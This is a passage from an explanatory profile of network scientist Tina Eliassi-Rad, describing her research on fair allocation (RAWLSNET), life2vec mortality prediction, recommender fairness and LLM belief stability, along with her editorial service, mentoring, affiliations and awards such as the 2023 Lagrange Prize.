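The main limitation they acknowledged is that talent can't be observed directly. For the Indian students they used an early test score instead, but family background also affects that score, so it could reintroduce the bias they wanted to remove. They recommended RAWLSNET for experts exploring possible policies and for generating "aspirational data", artificial records from an ideally fair society. If a learning program produces unfair results even from those records, biased data can't be the only cause.

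RAWLSNET partly follows Eliassi-Rad's claim. It treats hiring as the end of a chain of earlier decisions, but it assumes the rest of society stays the same. If a college changed its admissions this much, employers might value its degrees differently, and the calculation doesn't account for that feedback.

### life2vec: predicting lives from Danish records

In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2024, published online in December 2023), Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues applied language-model methods to national registers covering about six million people in Denmark. Their model, life2vec, represents a life as a text. Each event, such as a hospital visit or a month's pay, becomes a short "sentence" of codes for details like diagnosis, job, town and income, along with the date and the person's age.

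The model first learned how the codes relate to one another, representing each as a list of 280 numbers. The researchers did not give it the codes' meanings, but it put the 100 income levels in the right order. They then used records from 2008 to 2015 to predict which people aged 35 to 65 would die in the four years from January 2016.

The researchers measured accuracy with a version of the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing. They adjusted it for people with unknown outcomes, such as those who had emigrated. life2vec scored 0.41, which was 11% better than the other methods they tried, including life tables and simpler neural networks, but it still made many wrong predictions about individuals. The model also predicted answers to personality questions.

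Eliassi-Rad told Northeastern University's news service that prediction was a way to check whether such models work, and that nobody should use the tool to make predictions about real people.

In Nature Computational Science's *Peer Review Information*, the referees are enthusiastic but raise some serious points. One asked why the researchers had predicted answers to a single personality question, since single answers are noisy and readers might suspect them of picking the question that worked best. Another asked whether the results depended on how the researchers had selected their data, and whether the model would work in other countries. A third pointed out that the records began in 2008, so the model had no data on most of an older person's life. This referee also suspected that the predictive power came more from the data than from the model. Comparing life2vec with other programs trained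 on the same records could not settle that, so the referee suggested comparing it with predictions from health records alone.

This referee also asked how the researchers could check deaths up to 2020 if their data stopped in 2015. The researchers explained in the published article that they had data up to 2020 but kept the later years out of training. All three referees were satisfied after the revisions. After publication, the researchers said they had not yet studied the question about other countries.

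life2vec fits Eliassi-Rad's central claim less well than the work on democracy does. It combines parts of life that researchers often study separately, but it reads each person's life as a separate sequence and does not consider what would happen if an insurer or employer acted on its predictions. Her warning covers what the model leaves out.

### Recommender systems

In 2025 Eliassi-Rad, David Liu and Jackie Baek published *When Collaborative Filtering is not Collaborative* at FAccT, a conference on fairness in computing. Collaborative filtering means recommending to people what others with similar tastes liked. The paper is about unfairness caused by principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to compress a large table into a few patterns, called components.

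A small example shows how PCA can fail users. Sixty people like only a blockbuster, film A, and ten others like two small films, B and C. A table of people and films has a 1 for each film that a person likes. In the simplest form of PCA, which does not subtract averages first, the component for A accounts for 60 of the 1s and the component for B and C accounts for 20. A system that can keep only one component keeps A's, because that gives the smallest total error. It then can't recommend C to a new user who likes B, even though everyone who liked B also liked C. A's component is not much use for recommendations either, because it contains only one film.

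Keeping a second component would solve the problem here, but a service with millions of items has to discard most of its components, and people with unusual tastes are likely to depend on the discarded ones. This is a small example of Eliassi-Rad's complaint about objective functions, since a model can have the lowest total error and still fail completely for a minority.

Recommendations also affect the data that later systems learn from, because people choose from what they are shown. *Human-AI coevolution* (2025), by Dino Pedreschi, Eliassi-Rad and 15 others, is about this kind of mutual influence between people and AI.

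Her 2026 paper with Liu and three others, *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations*, addresses recommenders' tendency to favour what is already popular. It gives more weight to "power-niche" users, who are very active and have niche tastes. In the film example, counting each fan of B and C four times would raise their component from 20 to 80, and the system would keep it. But the system would then drop A's component, to the detriment of 60 people, so the choice of weights matters.

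### Her current research programmes

Eliassi-Rad lists three current programmes. "Trustworthy Network Science" aims to make machine learning on networks more stable and easier to explain. "Just Machine Learning" covers the social systems around algorithms. "Formal Epistemology in the Age of Generative AI" uses the mathematics of belief and evidence to study what AI systems treat as true.

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, September 2026) illustrates this third programme. It examines which of a language model's beliefs hold up when other information comes into play. A model might support "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly but also treat "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, which would make its belief about Oslo more fragile than its belief about Paris.

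To measure this, they trained a probe, a small program that reads a language model's internal numbers and estimates the probabilities that it treats a statement as true, false or neither. A statement counts as a belief if "true" is the most likely of the three. The stability of a belief P is

γ(P) = the share of other statements *x*, among those the model does not reject, for which Pr(P | *x*) > *t*

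The threshold *t* is the lowest probability of "true" among the model's beliefs. To estimate Pr(P | *x*), the researchers gave the model the sentence "Given *x*, P" and applied a probe to it. If a belief stays above the threshold in three of four such sentences, its stability is 0.75.

They tested 12 language models on statements about cities, medicine and the meanings of words. Beliefs about cities were the most stable, with a typical score of 0.88, against 0.71 for medicine and 0.74 for words. A belief's probability alone explained less than half of the variation in its stability. The researchers then challenged the models repeatedly in conversation and compared beliefs that had started with similar probabilities. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the less stable beliefs shifted more on average.

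That result suggests that the measure picks up something real about how models behave. Exactly what is less certain, because a probe infers the "beliefs" from a model's internal numbers. With three possible answers, a statement can also count as a belief when its probability of being true is only slightly above one third. Different models tended to have the same unusually fragile beliefs, but Dies and colleagues acknowledge that this could be because the study used the same statements and the same kind of probe for every model, rather than because of how each model's beliefs fit together.

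## What part has she played in running her field, and how has it been recognised?

Eliassi-Rad has also helped decide which papers her colleagues can publish. Computer scientists publish much of their research as full papers at conferences, where program chairs recruit reviewers, assign papers to them, settle disagreements and make the final decisions. At a journal, an action editor handles one submission at a time, picks its reviewers, and decides whether to accept it, reject it or ask for changes. An associate editor does much the same work, though the editor-in-chief may make the final decision.

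The table shows her main posts, with dates from Eliassi-Rad's CV.

| Post | Field | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Action editor, *Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery* | Data mining | September 2009 to January 2019 |
| Associate editor, *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering* | Databases and data mining | April 2015 to July 2017 |
| Program co-chair, NetSci | Network science | June 2017 |
| Program co-chair, KDD | Data mining | August 2017 |
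| Program co-chair, DSAA | Data science | October 2018 |
| Editorial board member, *SIAM Review* | Applied mathematics | From January 2019 |
| Action editor, *Journal of Machine Learning Research* | Machine learning | From February 2019 |
| Program co-chair, IC2S2 | Computational social science | July 2020 |

She took on increasingly senior roles at KDD, where she also published her first Livermore paper and later ReFeX and RolX. She joined its program committee in 2004, and was proceedings chair in 2006, tutorials co-chair in 2010 and workshops chair in 2015. In 2017 she co-chaired the research track, two months after NetSci, so that summer she helped choose the papers for leading conferences in both data mining and network science. She chaired KDD's best paper committee in 2019 and its dissertation award committee in 2021.

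She still held editorial posts at *SIAM Review* and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* when she wrote her CV in April 2021. Her Northeastern University faculty page mentions KDD, NetSci and IC2S2 but none of her editorial work, so it is unclear whether she still holds either post.

She has also judged funding proposals. She sat on National Science Foundation review panels 13 times between 2003 and spring 2021, and she reviewed for the Army Research Office every year from 2015 to 2018.

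### Teaching and mentoring

At Rutgers, Eliassi-Rad created an undergraduate course, "Introduction to Data Science". She taught it as a special topic in autumn 2013, and the university approved it as a regular course in 2014. She then helped create bachelor's and master's degrees in data science at Northeastern, which approved both in 2016, the year she arrived.

Her seminar for first-year honours students at Northeastern, "Algorithms that Affect Lives", is closer to her later research. She created the course and taught it twice in 2020. In the Santa Fe Institute interview, she cited Safiya Noble, who wrote *Algorithms of Oppression*, as saying that people who know nothing about society have no business designing technology for it. Eliassi-Rad added that "one of our jobs" was to teach computer scientists about complex systems.

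She also taught other researchers, in 14 conference tutorials between 2012 and 2019. Three were about incomplete networks, and she gave all three with people from her own research groups.

In 2010, her last year at Livermore, the US Department of Energy gave her an Outstanding Mentor Award. The award recognises dedication to preparing students for careers in science through well-developed research projects, according to OLCF (2011), one of the department's supercomputing centres. Mentees nominate the winners, so the award is some evidence that the people she supervised thought well of her. Her interns at Livermore included seven doctoral students, some of them from MIT, Berkeley and Georgia Tech.

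Five postdocs had left her group by April 2021, and three of them went straight into tenure-track jobs:

- Sucheta Soundarajan, who worked on MaxOutProbe and MaxReach, at Syracuse University
- Sahely Bhadra at the Indian Institute of Technology Palakkad
- Senjuti Basu Roy at the University of Washington, Tacoma

The other two became research scientists, Michele Berlingerio at IBM in Dublin and Mengxiao Zhu at ETS Research in Princeton.

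Most of the Rutgers doctoral students whose first jobs she lists went to companies. Priya Govindan, who worked with her for six years and was first author of both 2014 papers on de-anonymisation, joined Walmart Labs. Three others went to Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but according to her CV, she supervised each for less than a year, so she may have had little influence on where they went.

Some of her students published with her as undergraduates or master's students. In 2019 she wrote a paper with the doctoral student Benjamin Miller, the master's student Alexander Gomez, the undergraduate Mustafa Çamurcu and Kevin Chan. The paper, on making programs that classify the nodes of a network harder to fool, won the best paper award at a workshop on mining and learning with graphs. Çamurcu's first job was at Google. David Liu, who began his doctorate with her in autumn 2020, was first author of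 the RAWLSNET paper in spring 2021, and the two were still publishing together in 2026.

### Santa Fe, Vermont and Turin

The Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, specialises in complex systems, and its external professors keep their main jobs elsewhere. Eliassi-Rad said in the interview that she became connected with the institute through Cris Moore, a computer scientist there whom she already knew. They talked about algorithmic justice while Moore was visiting Boston, and those conversations led to her joining what she called "the SFI family". The institute's external faculty also included Tom Mitchell, whose unfinished textbook she had studied from in the 1990s.

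The Santa Fe Institute's *SFI welcomes 9 new external researchers* announced the appointments of Eliassi-Rad, the political scientist Kathy Powers, the mathematician Mason Porter and six others. The announcement is undated, but she was probably appointed in 2021, because her April 2021 CV doesn't list the position and she already held it when she recorded the podcast later that year. She had given a colloquium at the institute in June 2020.

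Her Santa Fe Institute profile lists her as an external professor and a member of the Science Steering Committee. The profile is undated but mentions her 2023 honours, so she may have left the committee since. She was still an external professor in 2025, according to the institute's *Mason Porter elected to NetSci Society* (2025).

She has a similar post at the University of Vermont's centre for complex systems. According to the university's *Vermont Complex Systems Center expands external faculty*, the centre's core team voted on the first group of external faculty in February 2021. Members serve for five years, mentor students and junior researchers, and collaborate on research. Her CV dates her appointment to 2021, so she was probably in that first group, whose terms were due to end in 2026. Her Northeastern faculty page still lists the affiliation.

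Her third outside affiliation is with the ISI Foundation, a research institute in Turin, where she was a Fellow from 2019 to 2022. The DSAA conference she co-chaired in October 2018 also took place in Turin. The foundation was later involved in her best-known prize.

### Honours for her research

Many of Eliassi-Rad's earlier awards were for single papers. In 2012, for example, a paper she wrote with Hanghang Tong and others won the best interdisciplinary paper award at CIKM, a conference on information and knowledge management. The paper dealt with adding or removing edges to control how things spread through a network.

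Honours for her work as a whole came later. In 2021 Women in AI Ethics put her on its list of "100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics". Fondazione CRT's *Lagrange Prize 2023* (2023) gives the list's name as the stronger "100 Most Influential Women" in the field.

In 2022 she and the economist Alicia Sasser Modestino received Northeastern's Excellence in Research and Creative Activity Award, which goes to one or two full-time faculty members a year. David Luzzi, the senior vice provost for research, said in a university report that it honours "outstanding research and creative endeavors of national and international significance".

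Eliassi-Rad received the Lagrange Prize, awarded for research on complex systems, in 2023. Fondazione CRT, a foundation in Turin, established the prize in 2008, and the ISI Foundation coordinates it. Fondazione CRT cited her contributions to computer science, AI and network science, and their practical effects in areas from personalised web search to cybersecurity. It also called her a leading figure in the debate on AI and ethics. The prize therefore recognised both her early work and her later focus on society.

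Fondazione CRT counted it in her favour that government agencies had used her research against fraud and cybercrime. Two months after the ceremony, Northeastern published her remarks about a crisis of conscience over security uses of her work.

Fondazione CRT calls the prize "the highest international award for complex systems science", and ISI Foundation's *Intelligenza artificiale ed etica* (2023) makes the same claim and extends it to data science. Both organisations run the prize, so they have an interest in saying so. The news service of Northeastern University, her employer, also called it the top global award for the study of complex systems. WIA Report's *Tina Eliassi-Rad Honored by the CRT Foundation for Her Research* (2023) wrote that the prize "is considered" the highest of its kind, without saying by whom. The Santa Fe Institute (2023), several of whose own researchers have won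 it, just called it "prestigious".

That seems fair, given the earlier winners. Giorgio Parisi won in 2009, twelve years before his Nobel Prize in Physics. Albert-László Barabási and Mark Newman, two of the "bridge" authors in the RolX test, won in 2011 and 2014. Jure Leskovec, who leads the SNAP software project, shared the 2015 prize.

She also had close ties to the organisers. Alessandro Vespignani, who had been president of the ISI Foundation since October 2022, praised her work when the prize was announced. He was also director of Northeastern's Network Science Institute, where she is a core faculty member. In 2020 they had written reports together on how Americans' movements changed during the COVID-19 outbreak. *Social AI and the Challenges of the Human-AI Ecosystem*, which they wrote with others, came out in June 2023, the month the prize was announced. Her ISI fellowship had ended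 the year before.

A scientific commission chooses the winner, and none of these ties shows that Vespignani influenced its choice. But the ties make the prize weaker evidence of her standing than the same honour from people who did not know her.

She accepted the prize in Turin on 10 July 2023. Four days later, at the NetSci conference in Vienna, the Network Science Society named her one of seven new fellows, as Santa Fe Institute's *Two SFI external faculty named Network Science Society Fellows* (2023) reported. The fellowship recognises significant contributions both to research and to the community of network scientists, according to Aalto University's *Fellow of the Network Science Society*. Her work on the NetSci program in 2017 is an example of her contributions to the community.

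That September, Northeastern installed her as the first Joseph E. Aoun Professor, in recognition of her accomplishments. The chair is named after the university's president. Alan McKim, vice chair of the university's board of trustees, gave $25 million to endow eight such professorships. At the ceremony, the provost, David Madigan, said that endowed professorships help universities keep outstanding scholars and pay for "novel and risky new research".

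Her Northeastern faculty page lists no honours from 2024 onwards. It may be incomplete, since it also leaves out the Network Science Society fellowship.
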